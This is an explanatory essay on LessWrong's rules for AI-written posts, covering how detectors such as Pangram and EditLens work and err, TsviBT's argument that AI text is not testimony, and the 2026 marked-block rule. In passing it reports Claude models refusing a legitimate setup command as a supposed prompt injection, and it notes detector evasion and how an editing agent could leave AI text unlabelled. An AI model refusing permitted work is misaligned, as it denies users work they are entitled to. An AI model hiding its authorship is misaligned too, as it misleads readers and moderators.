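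The research-like posts made some users question whether AI wording was the right thing to filter. One of them, Dagon, asked why the site should welcome a heavily AI-assisted post from a junior researcher in MATS, a training programme for alignment research, but turn away a similar post from an outsider. Another user answered that the junior researcher would learn from readers' comments, while feedback on slop was wasted, and proposed a separate channel with lower standards for students.

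Dagon also thought a model would have made the same argument better, and pasted in a version that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in about a tenth of the time. Raemon found it oddly empty. He said Dagon's own comment had explained how the problem worked and shown what Dagon believed, while the AI version called for a signal of quality without addressing how hard it is to find one. Dagon reread the AI version and agreed. It had looked good enough at first glance that Dagon hadn't examined it as critically as their own writing. Dagon now accepted heavy AI use as a workable proxy for low quality, but doubted it would stay one for long.

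## How AI-text detectors work and how often they err

LessWrong and the EA Forum now both run submissions through a detector, a classifier that estimates how much of a text a language model wrote. The EA Forum uses Pangram, whose technology Pew also used to survey the web. In its 2026 announcement, LessWrong mentioned an automated detection pipeline but did not name the detector. A commenter on the announcement who had access to the site's scores suggested that one test of a post was whether it scored highly on Pangram. LessWrong therefore probably uses Pangram too, which would mean the two forums' filters have the same weaknesses.

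### How Pangram trains a detector

Some detectors measure how predictable each word of a text is to a language model, on the theory that models choose likelier words than people do. This method fails on famous documents such as the Declaration of Independence, which models have seen in training and therefore find very predictable. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe a different method. Their company trains a neural network on matched human and AI texts and lets it find the differences:

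1. The engineers collect human writing from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. Their pool held about 28 million documents, including 15 million reviews and 3 million scientific papers. They set 4 million aside for testing.
2. For each human text they select, they have a language model write a twin on the same subject and of about the same length. For a student essay, they ask the model to suggest a title and then to write an essay with that title. The network can't then succeed just by learning which topics or lengths models prefer.
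3. They train a first version. It stops improving at around 40,000 examples for each type of text, because most examples are too easy to teach it anything more.
4. They run this version on the rest of the human pool and collect its false positives, the human-written texts that it flags as AI-written. They make AI twins of these texts, add both to the training set and train again, repeating the process until the results stop improving.

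By the company's own figures, the fourth step made the biggest difference. It cut the false positive rate on the reserved texts from 2.29 percent to 0.02 percent, or one text in 5,000. For scientific papers the rate fell from 1.54 to 0.04 percent.

The network gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and whoever uses the detector chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. Pangram's earlier detector almost always gave scores close to 0 or 1, even to human drafts that a model had only polished, so a score of 0.6 from it didn't mean that a model had written 60 percent of the words.

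### Measuring how much a model edited

Many of the hard cases on LessWrong involve polished drafts, like the lawyer's post on AGI bans. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a detector for this kind of text. Three of its four authors worked at Pangram.

They took human texts from before 2022 and had language models edit them, using 303 different instructions such as correcting mistakes or adding description. They then measured how far each edited version had moved from the original. One measure converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates

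change = 1 − similarity

so that identical texts get 0 and heavier edits get higher values. The network learns to predict this number from the edited version alone, since a moderator rarely has the author's first draft.

An EditLens score estimates how much a model changed a text, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a model wrote half the words. A thorough paraphrase can score high even if every idea came from the author. To check the measure, the researchers asked three people who read AI text daily which of two edited versions contained more AI editing. Agreement was only moderate, which suggests that the amount of AI editing is partly a matter of opinion.

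EditLens sorted test texts into human, AI-edited and AI-written with 90 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for Pangram's earlier detector and 75 percent for the competing GPTZero. It was somewhat less accurate on emails, which its training data did not include, and less accurate still on text from a language model it had not been trained on. The second weakness matters more for a forum because new models appear every few months.

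In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), scores below 0.16 on an open version of EditLens counted as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited, and higher scores as AI-generated. Edited texts contained "notably" 27 times as often as human ones, and "consequently" about 21 times as often.

A single score can't show where in a post the editing happened, so *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word. Its overall score is the scope of the editing (how much of the text it touched) multiplied by its intensity. A post in which a model heavily rewrote one paragraph (scope 0.2, intensity 0.9) would therefore get the same score, 0.18, as one in which it lightly adjusted nearly every sentence (scope 0.9, intensity 0.2). A moderator would probably want to treat these posts differently, especially on a site that asks authors to mark the parts a model wrote.

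### Independent tests

Pangram has a commercial interest in low error rates, so tests by outsiders deserve more weight. Three such tests cover a range of texts and models. Jabarian and Imas (2025) audited four detectors in a University of Chicago study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, and declared no financial interest in any of them. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) compared detectors with human readers in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, though Iyyer later co-wrote the EditLens paper with Pangram's staff. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on text from newer models.

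| Test | Human texts | Human texts Pangram flagged | AI texts Pangram missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 150 magazine and news articles | 3 (2%) | 0 of 90 |
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | 1,992 passages from news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés | 0 | 1.3–2.7%, depending on the model |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages from blogs, fiction and scientific writing | 0 | 0 of 297 |

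The AI texts in the table came from ordinary requests, with no attempt to disguise them. Epoch AI used text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the detector still worked on models released well after the earlier tests.

Other detectors did worse, though the gap depended on the test. In Epoch AI's test, GPTZero also flagged no human text and missed only 2 AI passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19 human passages, 16 of them fiction. An older open-source detector in the Chicago audit flagged about 90 percent of the human passages even with a threshold of 0.9, which made it useless for moderation. When a commenter pastes a result from an unnamed online checker, as someone did with the lawyer's post, readers can't tell which sort of detector produced it.

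A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a true error rate as high as 0.6 percent. This follows from a standard rule of thumb that if a test finds no errors in *n* independent cases, the true rate could be as high as 3/*n*. The uncertainty is somewhat larger here because Epoch AI took five passages from each author, so the passages aren't fully independent.

A bigger problem is that Pangram may have been trained on some of the human-written test passages. Those in the Chicago audit and Epoch AI's test all predate ChatGPT, so the researchers could be sure that people wrote them. Wheeler (2026), in *pangram is good*, recommends testing detectors on text this old because nobody can know the true share of AI writing in a recent collection. But Pangram's training data also includes millions of public documents from that period, including reviews and books.

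Tests on old texts also can't show how often the detector wrongly flags people writing today, after years of reading chatbot prose. If many people naturally sound like ChatGPT, as the lawyer on LessWrong apparently did, the false positive rate for current writing could be higher than in any of these tests, and it would be very hard to measure.

The EA Forum's moderators called their own Pangram scans "remarkably accurate" but published no figures. Both forums have large archives from before ChatGPT, so they could at least measure how often Pangram wrongly flags human-written posts of the kind they publish.

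### Short texts, edited texts and non-native writers

Comments are often much shorter than the passages in these tests. Jabarian and Imas looked separately at about 160 human passages of under 50 words. Pangram flagged none of the blog and news passages, about 2 percent of the Amazon reviews and 2.5 percent of the restaurant reviews. It missed 22 percent of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4, though there were only about nine, judging from the reported percentages. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the short texts. A flag on a two-sentence comment is therefore weaker evidence than a flag on an essay.

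None of the three independent tests included human drafts that a model had edited, so the error rates for these come mainly from Pangram's own researchers. In their tests, Pangram's EditLens detector was 96 percent accurate at separating fully AI-written texts from everything else, and 94 percent accurate at separating untouched human texts from those with any AI involvement. Pangram's earlier detector was only 81 percent accurate on the second task. A forum that objects only to fully AI-written posts can therefore expect fewer mistakes than one that wants to catch every AI edit.

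The available figures for Pangram on non-native English writers also come from the company. Earlier researchers had used 91 essays from the TOEFL English test to show that several detectors were biased against these writers. Emi and Spero reported that Pangram flagged none of those 91, none of 3,907 essays by school students learning English, and about five (0.09 percent) of 5,600 essays by undergraduates at Asian universities. Pangram's training pool included 165,000 texts by English learners, which probably helped.

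These results are encouraging, but they concern people who wrote without help. If a detector flags a post whose author had a model correct their English, the flag may be right about the wording, in which case the author's disagreement is with the rule. When Thai and colleagues applied nine default Grammarly commands to 197 human texts, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. A non-native author is therefore probably much less likely to be flagged if they ask a model only to fix errors than if they ask it to redraft the post.

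### How well people do

Moderators still make many decisions by eye. Russell and colleagues tested how reliable this is by hiring nine native English speakers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. A language model wrote the other half, each from the title and subtitle of a published article.

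Four of the readers rarely or never used language models for writing. In the first batch of 60 articles, they caught 57 percent of the AI articles but also flagged about 52 percent of the human ones, which is little better than chance. Even so, they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. They tended to treat unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, and some assumed that correct grammar pointed to a human author.

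The other five readers often used language models for writing or editing. They caught 93 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3 to 4 percent of the human ones. They knew which words models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. Over five batches, their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles.

This is good evidence that some people can do the task very well, but the researchers did not pick these five at random. After one reader in the initial group did almost perfectly, they recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Individual results also varied a lot. One of the five wrongly flagged 30 percent of the human articles in the batch that used Claude, and another caught only 5 of the 30 articles written by o1-pro, then a new OpenAI model.

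LessWrong's moderators read chatbot prose every day and probably resemble the better group, but they usually work under worse conditions. The readers earned $2 an article, or $15 to $30 an hour, so they spent roughly 4 to 8 minutes on each and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. Habryka's team spends roughly a minute or less on an obviously AI-written post. A second moderator's opinion would help most on borderline posts, where a single reader's blind spots matter most.

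### The same flag on new and established users

Even an accurate detector can lead to many wrong accusations if AI-written posts are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. Pangram did better than this in most of the tests above. The table shows the results this detector would give if a forum scanned 1,000 posts.

| Share of posts that are AI-written | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Flags that are right |
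|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 5 of 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 9.9 of 990 | 48% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Only the mix of posts changes, and when AI posts are rare, the few mistakes on a large number of human posts add up to as many flags as the correct ones. In general, if *p* is the share of AI-written posts, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

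share of flags that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

New users on LessWrong are probably close to the top row, judging by Raemon's estimate of the morning queue, so a flag on one of their posts would almost certainly be right. Nobody knows which row describes established users. If 10 percent of their posts are AI-written, most flags on them would also be right, but if only 1 percent are, about half the flags would be on human-written posts.

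When LessWrong extended automatic rejection to established users, it also lowered the threshold. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text. The trade-off was small for Pangram in the Chicago audit. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 cut false positives from 0.1 percent to zero and increased the share of Claude Opus 4 texts it missed from 1.2 to 2.9 percent.

Jabarian and Imas suggest first deciding how many false accusations are acceptable, then setting the detector's threshold to stay below that limit. A forum could set a stricter limit for established users, who have usually given readers some evidence that they write their own posts. If only 1 percent of posts are AI-written, the false positive rate in the example would have to fall to about 0.1 percent for 90 percent of flags to be right. By the earlier rule of thumb, confirming a rate that low would require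 testing the detector on about 3,000 human-written posts, which could come from LessWrong's older posts, without a single false flag.

### What a score leaves out

People can also evade detectors deliberately. When Epoch AI tested one evasion method, the three detectors missed between 10 and 18 percent of the AI passages. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of human writing than a high score is of AI writing.

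Spero, Pangram's chief executive, compared his product to the machine that identifies artificial humans in a Philip K. Dick novel. "In a sense," he said in CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), "we're detecting whether something is an android or a human." The comparison is too strong for forum posts, because a post can have a human author and still be worded by a model. A detector estimates who chose the words, not who had the ideas, how carefully anyone checked them, or whether they are true. Emi and Spero wrote that AI detection is no substitute for checking the facts in a text, and they strongly discouraged schools from using a score as the only evidence of cheating.

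Detectors score a post's wording, which can be a poor guide to how much a person or a model contributed. Neel Nanda said that four of his popular posts, drafted from dictation, had involved substantial help from a model, and that he would have had to label them under his reading of LessWrong's new rule. LessWrong's detector gave all four a score of 0.0. Those scores may well be right about the wording, since Nanda said that most of the phrasing in his posts is his own. Conversely, if a researcher spends months on an experiment and gives a model detailed notes to write up, the post could score close to 1, as could an essay that someone requested in a single sentence and never read.

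## The argument that AI text is not testimony

Detectors estimate whether a person or an AI chose the words of a post, which is useful only if readers have some reason to care. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025) gives the fullest argument that they do. TsviBT crossposted the essay from his own blog to LessWrong in autumn 2025, and it informed the site's 2026 rule that authors must mark AI text. Testimony here means a statement of a person's own belief, which others can question them about and hold them accountable for.

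### The argument step by step

TsviBT's summary of his case has four steps:

1. Readers care about more than the words of a text. They also want contact with the thinking that produced it, and often want this more.
2. As of 2025, no such thinking lies behind text from a language model.
3. AI text therefore can't do the job that human writing does in communication.
4. So people should not share AI text as though someone wrote it, and it is unwise to read it that way.

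The conclusion applies to AI text that someone passes off as a person's writing. People can still post a chatbot's answer if they label it as one.

TsviBT argues that readers rely partly on how a text came about to interpret it and to decide how to deal with the person who published it. This is a reply to the objection that readers see only the words, so if two people publish identical texts, it shouldn't matter to readers that the two think in completely different ways.

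One commenter illustrated this with two imaginary LessWrong posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, an unproved claim about whole numbers. Anyone can check the number, so the post is just as valuable if a model wrote it. The other collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses from interviews with Vietnam War veterans in nursing homes. If a model made up the accounts, the post is worthless, even if no reader could tell.

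Readers can check only part of most alignment research. They can rerun an experiment if the author shares the code, but they have to take the author's word that a result was surprising, that two other methods failed first, or that the explanation in the last paragraph is only a guess.

### What a person adds by asserting something

People can't check most of what others tell them, including expert opinions and personal stories, so they need ways to decide whom to believe. One way is reputation. TsviBT points out that people keep track of who has been right and about what, so you might trust one friend on mathematics and another on handling emotions. This works only if speakers accept damage to their reputation when they are wrong. Someone who makes a false claim and then explains that it was only chatbot output is trying to avoid that damage.

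Readers can also ask an author for an example or a definition, or ask which explanations they rejected and which part they are least sure of. An author who had a model write the post may have no answer, because they never considered the question.

Questioning also helps people trace a claim to its source. In TsviBT's example, David thinks people should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both heard this from Eve, David can find out by asking them that he has one source instead of two. AI text tends to repeat a vague consensus without sources. If two forum users ask the same model about an experiment and post its answers as their own, the posts will look like two independent opinions.

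TsviBT also draws on his own experience of writing, which he says always gives him new thoughts. He compares having a model write for you to generating a video of your lookalike exercising. But an author who argues with a model for an hour before it drafts anything presumably gets some new thoughts too.

He also values awkward wording. He wants to see an author's concepts at work like gears, "including their missing teeth and rough edges". Even a literally false sentence can let a reader work out what the author was trying to say, but a model tends to replace it with something smoother and more familiar. A PhD student described this effect in the comments. The student sends rough notes on mathematical ideas to their supervisor, who has a model rewrite them and sends them back. The rewritten notes look more like a publication, but the student finds them garbled and not much help.

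TsviBT also found models much less likely than people to answer that they don't know. People asked about crop rotation or seventeenth-century Spain will usually admit it if they don't know, unless they want to seem knowledgeable. When he asked models about reproductive biology, they routinely gave him false, outdated or vague summaries. This is one person's experience in one field with the models of 2025, and of all the points in his essay it is the most likely to become outdated.

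### The dilemma about surprising text

TsviBT presents anyone thinking of posting AI text with a dilemma, which depends on whether the text contains anything surprising:

- If it does, and you haven't investigated thoroughly, you don't know that it is correct, so you shouldn't post it.
- If it does, and you have investigated thoroughly, you can write something better yourself. Even an unplanned stream of the most interesting things you learned would do.
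- If it doesn't, why post it?

The advice about unchecked surprises is hard to dispute, and LessWrong's first policy already told authors to leave out anything they hadn't verified. The advice about checked surprises is weaker, because it assumes that anyone who understands a subject can write about it well. One commenter called this false because writing readably is a separate skill that not everyone has. TsviBT would rather read the author's own clumsy version, but a reader with many other posts to read may not. Another commenter thought that if the surprising idea came from a model, retelling it in your own words would be plagiarism. They preferred to edit the model's text and disclose this to readers, which TsviBT's conclusion allows.

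The question about unsurprising text doesn't specify who should be surprised. A good distillation contains nothing new to its author or other experts, but it can save a student weeks. TsviBT partly answers this by comparing AI text to a bad review paper that cites everything and compresses nothing, which wouldn't help the student either. But an author could decide what to keep and cut, then ask a model to write the prose. If the draft keeps those choices, the dilemma gives no reason to reject the post.

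TsviBT would also rather have the prompt than the text it produced. This is reasonable when the prompt is one line long. Commenters pointed out that useful text often comes from a long conversation with many corrections, which a reader couldn't reproduce from a single prompt. Models also give different answers to the same prompt, companies keep changing the models, and the reader may not have access to the one the author used.

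### Whose testimony it isn't

TsviBT ends by describing a model's sentence as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason", a strong claim that AI text is nobody's testimony. One reader replied with the weaker claim that, even if models turn out to have minds, AI text "is not your testimony".

The moderator who announced LessWrong's 2026 rule relied on the weaker claim, that someone other than the poster produced the text. He wrote that this is enough, so nobody needs to be confident that AI text has no mind behind it. People usually object to plagiarism because it steals credit, but it also misinforms readers about what the supposed author believes. He imagined a reader asking an author why they were so confident of something, and the author rereading the model-written sentence and discovering that they weren't confident of it. A commenter on TsviBT's essay noted that much the same would apply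 to a hired ghostwriter.

The case for labeling AI text therefore doesn't need a premise about minds. Readers take an unlabeled post to be its author's own statements. If a model chose the words, the author may not believe some of the claims, or may not have noticed them. Readers then wrongly think the author vouches for those claims, a mistake that a label would have prevented.

| Case | If AI text is nobody's testimony | If it just isn't the poster's |
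|---|---|---|
| Unmarked AI text under a person's name | Misleads readers | Misleads readers |
| AI text marked with the model's name | Readers know, but there is still no one to engage with | No objection |
| Unmarked text from a future model that has a mind | The argument no longer applies | Misleads readers |

The weaker claim gives no reason to avoid labelled AI text. One commenter mostly wanted to know whether a text was right about the world, and was willing to read a model's work as long as they knew a model had written it. Another observed that the label can itself be testimony. If someone writes that they had a model summarise a document, reviewed the summary closely and think the model did a great job, they are vouching for the summary, and readers can hold them to that.

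Willison (2026), who blogs about language models, makes a similar distinction. He always writes text himself if it expresses an opinion or uses the word "I". He lets models update the documentation for his code, but he removes sentences such as "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain". That sentence may be true, but he objects to it because the model made up the reason it gives for a decision.

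### What philosophers count as testimony

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, reviews the leading philosophical theories of testimony and finds that they generally reserve it for people. Between them, these theories require that a testifier intend to tell someone something, that others can judge the testifier as a rational and responsible agent, and that others can trust the testifier rather than only rely on it, as they would on a machine. The philosopher Annette Baier explained that someone you trust can betray you, whereas something you merely rely on can only disappoint you.

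These theories support the claim that AI text is nobody's testimony, but they mostly assume that machines lack the necessary qualities. Freiman calls them anthropocentric for this reason. He also notes that people do form beliefs from what machines tell them, and that a conversation with ChatGPT changed his own views on affirmative action.

One of the definitions he discusses is also a problem for the weaker claim. According to Jennifer Lackey, a person who communicates something testifies to it if they reasonably intend to convey it, or if others reasonably take the communication to convey it. A person who posts unmarked AI text is communicating it, and readers reasonably take the post to convey what it states. By Lackey's definition, the poster seems to have testified to every sentence, including any they never read.

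TsviBT partly agrees, since he would hold people to whatever they post, even if they later said a chatbot wrote it. It may be more accurate to say that the poster has testified without the belief that testimony should express. That better fits Kave's complaint about the post on AGI bans, since the lawyer was clearly answerable for the post but may not have meant all of it as strongly as it was worded.

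Text can also inform people without being testimony. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", but accepts that listeners who learn the voice is automated can still have good grounds to believe it. Presumably they believe it because a railway company is responsible for the trains and the announcements. Sanford Goldberg, another philosopher Freiman discusses, writes that when a computer gives out false information, people blame the programmer or the way someone used the program. In the case of an AI-written forum post, the poster is the person who used the program.

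Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for a machine's statements. To qualify, the output must state a claim, the machine must generate and deliver it without direct human involvement, and it must seem to the audience like something a person might have produced. A post by an autonomous agent could meet these conditions. The usual forum post apparently could not, because a person prompted the model, chose the output and submitted it. That person therefore cannot use Freiman's category to pass responsibility to the machine.

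### Whether a mind lies behind AI text

Many replies to *LLM-generated text is not testimony* disputed its claim about minds. One commenter expected the argument to depend on unusual definitions of "thought" and compared it to denying that planes fly. Another objected to the statement that a model won't correct itself, run experiments or gain new information. This commenter said that GPT-5 had written code and corrected its own work when given a hard scientific problem, and that a model asked about a niche topic can look up what it needs.

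TsviBT narrowed his claim in response. He accepted that models may well have the mental states needed for grammar, for choosing between synonyms, and for knowing that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq. But he thought they lacked the deeper processes that generate concepts, which people need to do new science. A critic guessed that he was partly wrong about this too, arguing that models learn deep abstractions but mostly can't put them into words, much as people have limited insight into their own thinking. Someone else would accept that models don't consistently seek to investigate, but not that they never do.

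The commenters did not settle the question, and TsviBT conceded that it is hard to describe how models are not minds. He had also stated the premise as of 2025, so anyone who relies on it has to defend it again for each new generation of models. The moderator who picked the essay for LessWrong's mailing list disagreed with some of the broader claims about mental elements that models lack, but he didn't think the rest of the essay depended on them. He expected most of the essay's reasons to hold as models became more truthful.

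### Texts that people and models write together

One commenter raised a more practical objection, that the essay divides text into human-written and AI-written when most serious users work somewhere in between. At one end of the commenter's scale, a writer asks a model for a single synonym. In the middle, a writer and a model pass a draft back and forth, and both contribute something important. At the other end, someone prompts for an essay on Spanish history and posts the result. The commenter added that Claude had helped tighten the comment.

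TsviBT had already conceded much of this. He wrote in his summary that AI text "categorically" fails to do the job of human writing, but further down he said of authors who revise it, "The more you change it, the less my objection applies, quantitatively." He added that thinking about a text improves it only if you would change it when you found a problem, so an author who reads a draft five times but is determined to post it unchanged has contributed nothing. In a later comment he accepted that his objection is also weaker if an author was willing to change any of a hundred points but found them all correct. He expected this to be rare, because he thought AI text was so poor that anyone who checked it properly would change a lot.

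If that is right, an author could in principle check and adopt every sentence. People do something similar when they sign an open letter that somebody else drafted, although readers of the letter know that the signatories didn't choose the words. Neel Nanda suggested that authors could declare that they stood by a text as much as if they had written it. Habryka replied that this was roughly his own standard, but he didn't trust people to apply it. Many of the new users whose posts he considered slop made the same declaration, and he had been surprised by how often established users misjudged their own posts. His objection is about how reliably people check, which someone could measure, though he gave no figures.

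Authors can check a claim about the world even if a model worded it, but statements about their own experience are harder to adopt. Habryka pointed out that LessWrong posts often include such statements, for example "I was surprised by X". If a model invented the surprise, checking can't make it true, and Habryka thought that editing would usually fail to repair such a post.

The discussion of TsviBT's essay included a test of this argument. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, had recently published a LessWrong post that Claude had largely drafted from his outline. A commenter worried about its personal statements, including one about his unsupervised time online as a teenager. The commenter then found two of these statements word for word in the draft Shlegeris wrote before Claude's involvement, so those two were his testimony. Readers could confirm this only because he had published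 that draft.

### People who repeat what they haven't thought through

People also pass on claims they haven't examined. One commenter thought the essay should simply have told readers not to cite dubious sources without checking them. The same commenter considered recent models more reliable than most people, but called that a very low bar. Another reader had long been bored by people who argue for positions they don't hold, and now recognised the same shallowness in AI text.

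TsviBT accepted most of this. He wrote that language models were somewhat incidental to his point, and that people's statements today very often fail as testimony too. His essay includes examples from his own life. He once excitedly told a friend that someone had decoded the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an unknown script. The friend wasn't interested, because the news had reported the same thing a dozen times before. TsviBT also shared a report about lead in food supplements without finding out that the levels were harmless.

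A commenter compared AI text to anonymous posts, arguing that readers know nothing about an anonymous author either and can't tell whether the author is sincere. TsviBT answered that an anonymous author may still reply to questions, and that the post shows signs of the author's life and way of thinking.

One commenter pointed out that readers can question a model too, and more easily than they can question a book or a dead author. The commenter compared TsviBT's argument to Plato's complaints about writing, which haven't persuaded many people in over 2,000 years. But readers can't learn from a model's answers what the person who posted its text believes, and that person may not have formed a view.

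So careless human writing weakens the idea that AI text is uniquely bad, but it doesn't justify leaving AI text unmarked. Readers can discount a news story when they know someone is repeating it, but they won't know to discount a model's summary if they mistake it for the considered opinion of an alignment researcher.

### Raemon's version

The moderator Raemon agreed that AI text is not testimony but gave a different reason. In the discussion under LessWrong's announcement, he wrote that he cared less about false "I" statements than about the "implicit vouching" that each statement is interesting and adds something worthwhile to a wider conversation, whether or not it is the poster's opinion.

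TsviBT's account of assertion already includes this idea. He says that a person who asserts something also implies that it is relevant and that "this is a good thing for me to say right now". Raemon makes that implication central, which changes how the argument applies to careful authors. Someone could verify and agree with every sentence of an AI draft and still publish 2,000 words of which only 300 were worth reading. They would meet Nanda's proposed standard but not Raemon's. Claude's version of Dagon's comment failed in much the same way, since Dagon agreed with its argument but it offered readers little.

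Raemon's standard doesn't depend on whether models have minds, and it explains the complaint about padded posts better than an argument about belief. It is also harder to enforce, because a moderator has to judge whether each sentence was worth including, and many human authors would fail it too. Raemon wanted the site to discourage AI drafting more strongly than his colleagues did. He thought it was a mistake for more than 75 percent of LessWrong's users to give a model a significant part in their writing.

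## LessWrong's 2026 rule: marked blocks and automatic rejection

LessWrong announced its current rule on AI writing in the first half of March 2026, almost a year after its first one. Established users may now publish AI text if they put it in blocks that name the model. The site automatically rejects posts with too much AI text outside those blocks.

LessWrong introduced the rule together with a new text editor. It had told beta testers that it was building the editor mainly to make AI-related features easier to add. To demonstrate one of these features, the announcement included a block in which Claude Opus 4.6 explained the new blocks.

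### What counts as "LLM output"

The rule applies to what it calls "LLM output", which includes:

- text that a model wrote entirely
- text that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited or revised
- text that a model wrote and a person then edited or revised

It does not include:

- text that a person wrote and a model then lightly edited or revised
- text that a person wrote using facts, arguments or examples they found or developed with a model's help, unless they "borrow language" from the model
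- computer code

Authors must put all LLM output in an LLM content block, or in an ordinary collapsible section if everything in that section is LLM output. If a collapsible section mixes human and AI text, the author must mark the AI parts inside it.

The moderators did not define "substantially" beyond a footnote that reads, "We'll know it when we see it." They were wary of AI editing because it can change a text's meaning, as Habryka had argued in the NATO dispute, and authors tend to miss the changes.

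The definition depends partly on who wrote the first draft. A person's draft stays exempt if a model edits it only lightly, but a model's draft counts as LLM output however heavily a person revises it. Two authors could therefore end up with the same paragraph and only one would have to mark it. A detector can't enforce this distinction because it analyzes only the finished paragraph.

The new rule also drops the old guideline of one minute per 50 words. Authors need to show readers where the AI text is, but they no longer need to show that they worked hard on it.

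### What happens when an author submits a post

1. The author puts any LLM output into blocks and names the model in each block's header.
2. The software runs the post through a detector, leaving out the text inside the blocks.
3. If the rest scores above a threshold, the site rejects the post automatically.
4. If it scores below the threshold, an approved user's post goes live. A new user's post still has to get past a moderator.

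The third step used to apply only to new users. The moderators said they watched submissions for a few months before extending it to approved users and lowering the threshold. They have not published the threshold or a false positive rate for the site's own posts.

The site can now block an approved user's AI-assisted post, like the lawyer's on AGI bans, before anyone votes on it. This also makes a wrong flag more harmful, because it now blocks an established author's post that previously might only have drawn a critical comment.

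Automatic rejection was already common for newcomers. Shortly before the announcement, a user searched the moderation log and found about 12 cases in six months of a moderator rejecting something by hand under the AI-writing policy. The software had made the vast majority of the rejections. The same user counted 507 accepted posts in February 2026. These figures come from a quick text search for one label, so they may miss rejections recorded under another.

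An approved user can put an entire post in a block. The moderators told users to go ahead if they were confident that people would want to read such a post, but to pay attention to the votes and comments. If the results were poor, the moderators would "probably just tell people to cut it out".

### Whether newcomers may use AI text

The announcement and the older policy page seem to conflict on newcomers. According to the announcement, a new user's post that consists largely of LLM content blocks is "pretty unlikely" to get approved. The page for the 2025 policy, however, now bars first-time writers from using any AI text in their submissions.

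LessWrong added the ban to its policy page between April 2025 and August 2026, along with a link to the new rule. It isn't clear whether the moderators wrote the ban before or after the announcement.

The two statements also cover slightly different people. "First-time writers" have never submitted anything, while a new user may have posted once or twice without being approved. The safest reading is that a first submission should contain no AI text, and that later posts by a user still under review may include it in marked blocks but are unlikely to be accepted. A moderator later compared a first post to a job application and said that writing it with AI would probably, though not certainly, cause the applicant to fail.

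The old page's section on autonomous AI agents still applies unchanged.

### How AI agents can edit drafts

The new editor lets an AI agent work directly in an author's draft. The author changes the sharing settings and gives the draft's link to a tool such as Claude or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If the link allows only commenting, the agent can comment and suggest changes, which the author accepts or rejects one at a time. If the link allows editing, the agent can also change or delete text directly and insert LLM content blocks or small interactive programs.

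LessWrong's instructions for agents tell them to suggest changes unless the author has asked for direct edits, and to remind the author of the site's policy on AI writing. An agent asked for general feedback should check whether:

- the argument depends on premises that LessWrong readers may find unfamiliar or controversial
- each claim follows from those premises
- a sharp critic could point to something important that the author missed
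- the cited sources support what the author says about them
- the author has overlooked closely related work
- any sentences are unclear

The site's moderators most want authors to use this kind of help. It could improve a post's reasoning while leaving the wording to the author.

However, the interface doesn't force anyone to mark AI text. One command inserts a labelled block, with "AI Agent" as the default name if the agent doesn't give a model. Another inserts ordinary paragraphs, and a third replaces existing sentences. An agent with editing access could use the other two to write a whole post without a label, so the site still relies on the author's honesty and the detector.

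The feature also had practical problems. At launch, people using ChatGPT's website couldn't connect it to their drafts. A user who later tried to connect Claude reported that Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 refused to run the setup command, treating it as a prompt injection (a hostile instruction disguised as an ordinary message). In September 2026, LessWrong still described the interface as in development.

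### Rulings on borderline cases

Users soon asked about cases the definition left open, and the moderators answered many of these questions in the comments. The table lists their answers.

| What the author does | Does it need a block? |
|---|---|
| Dictates a draft, has a model transcribe it with light editing, and then revises it | No |
| Follows a model's suggestion to move a section | No |
| Accepts a model's changes to a few scattered sentences | No |
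| Reads a model's suggestions and makes the changes by hand | No |
| Lets a model rewrite several sentences in a row or add paragraphs | Yes |
| Uses a term or a set of concepts that came up in a chat | No |
| Copies a whole phrase from a chat, such as a heading | Yes |
| Has a model summarise a chat and then edits the summary heavily | Yes, with the label "LLM+Human" |
| Quotes someone else's text that may be AI-written | Yes, or a collapsible section, with a label such as "suspected LLM usage" |

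The ban on borrowed language caused the most confusion. One user had told a model about an experience and liked its description of a mental process "having reached equilibrium". The user asked whether a post that used those three words, and explained them in the author's own terms, would need a block. Another user called the ban completely unworkable because anyone who talks to models regularly will pick up terms from them. A moderator answered that the ban was about whole phrases, such as the headings that ChatGPT and Claude often write, and encouraged people to talk to models a lot while writing. By that standard, the equilibrium post would probably not need a block.

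The line between light and heavy editing is still imprecise. Habryka put it somewhere between suggesting changes to "a relatively sparse number of individual sentences" and rewriting several in a row. An author who accepts changes to every third sentence of a long post fits neither description. But authors can check their posts against this ruling more easily than against the word "substantially" alone.

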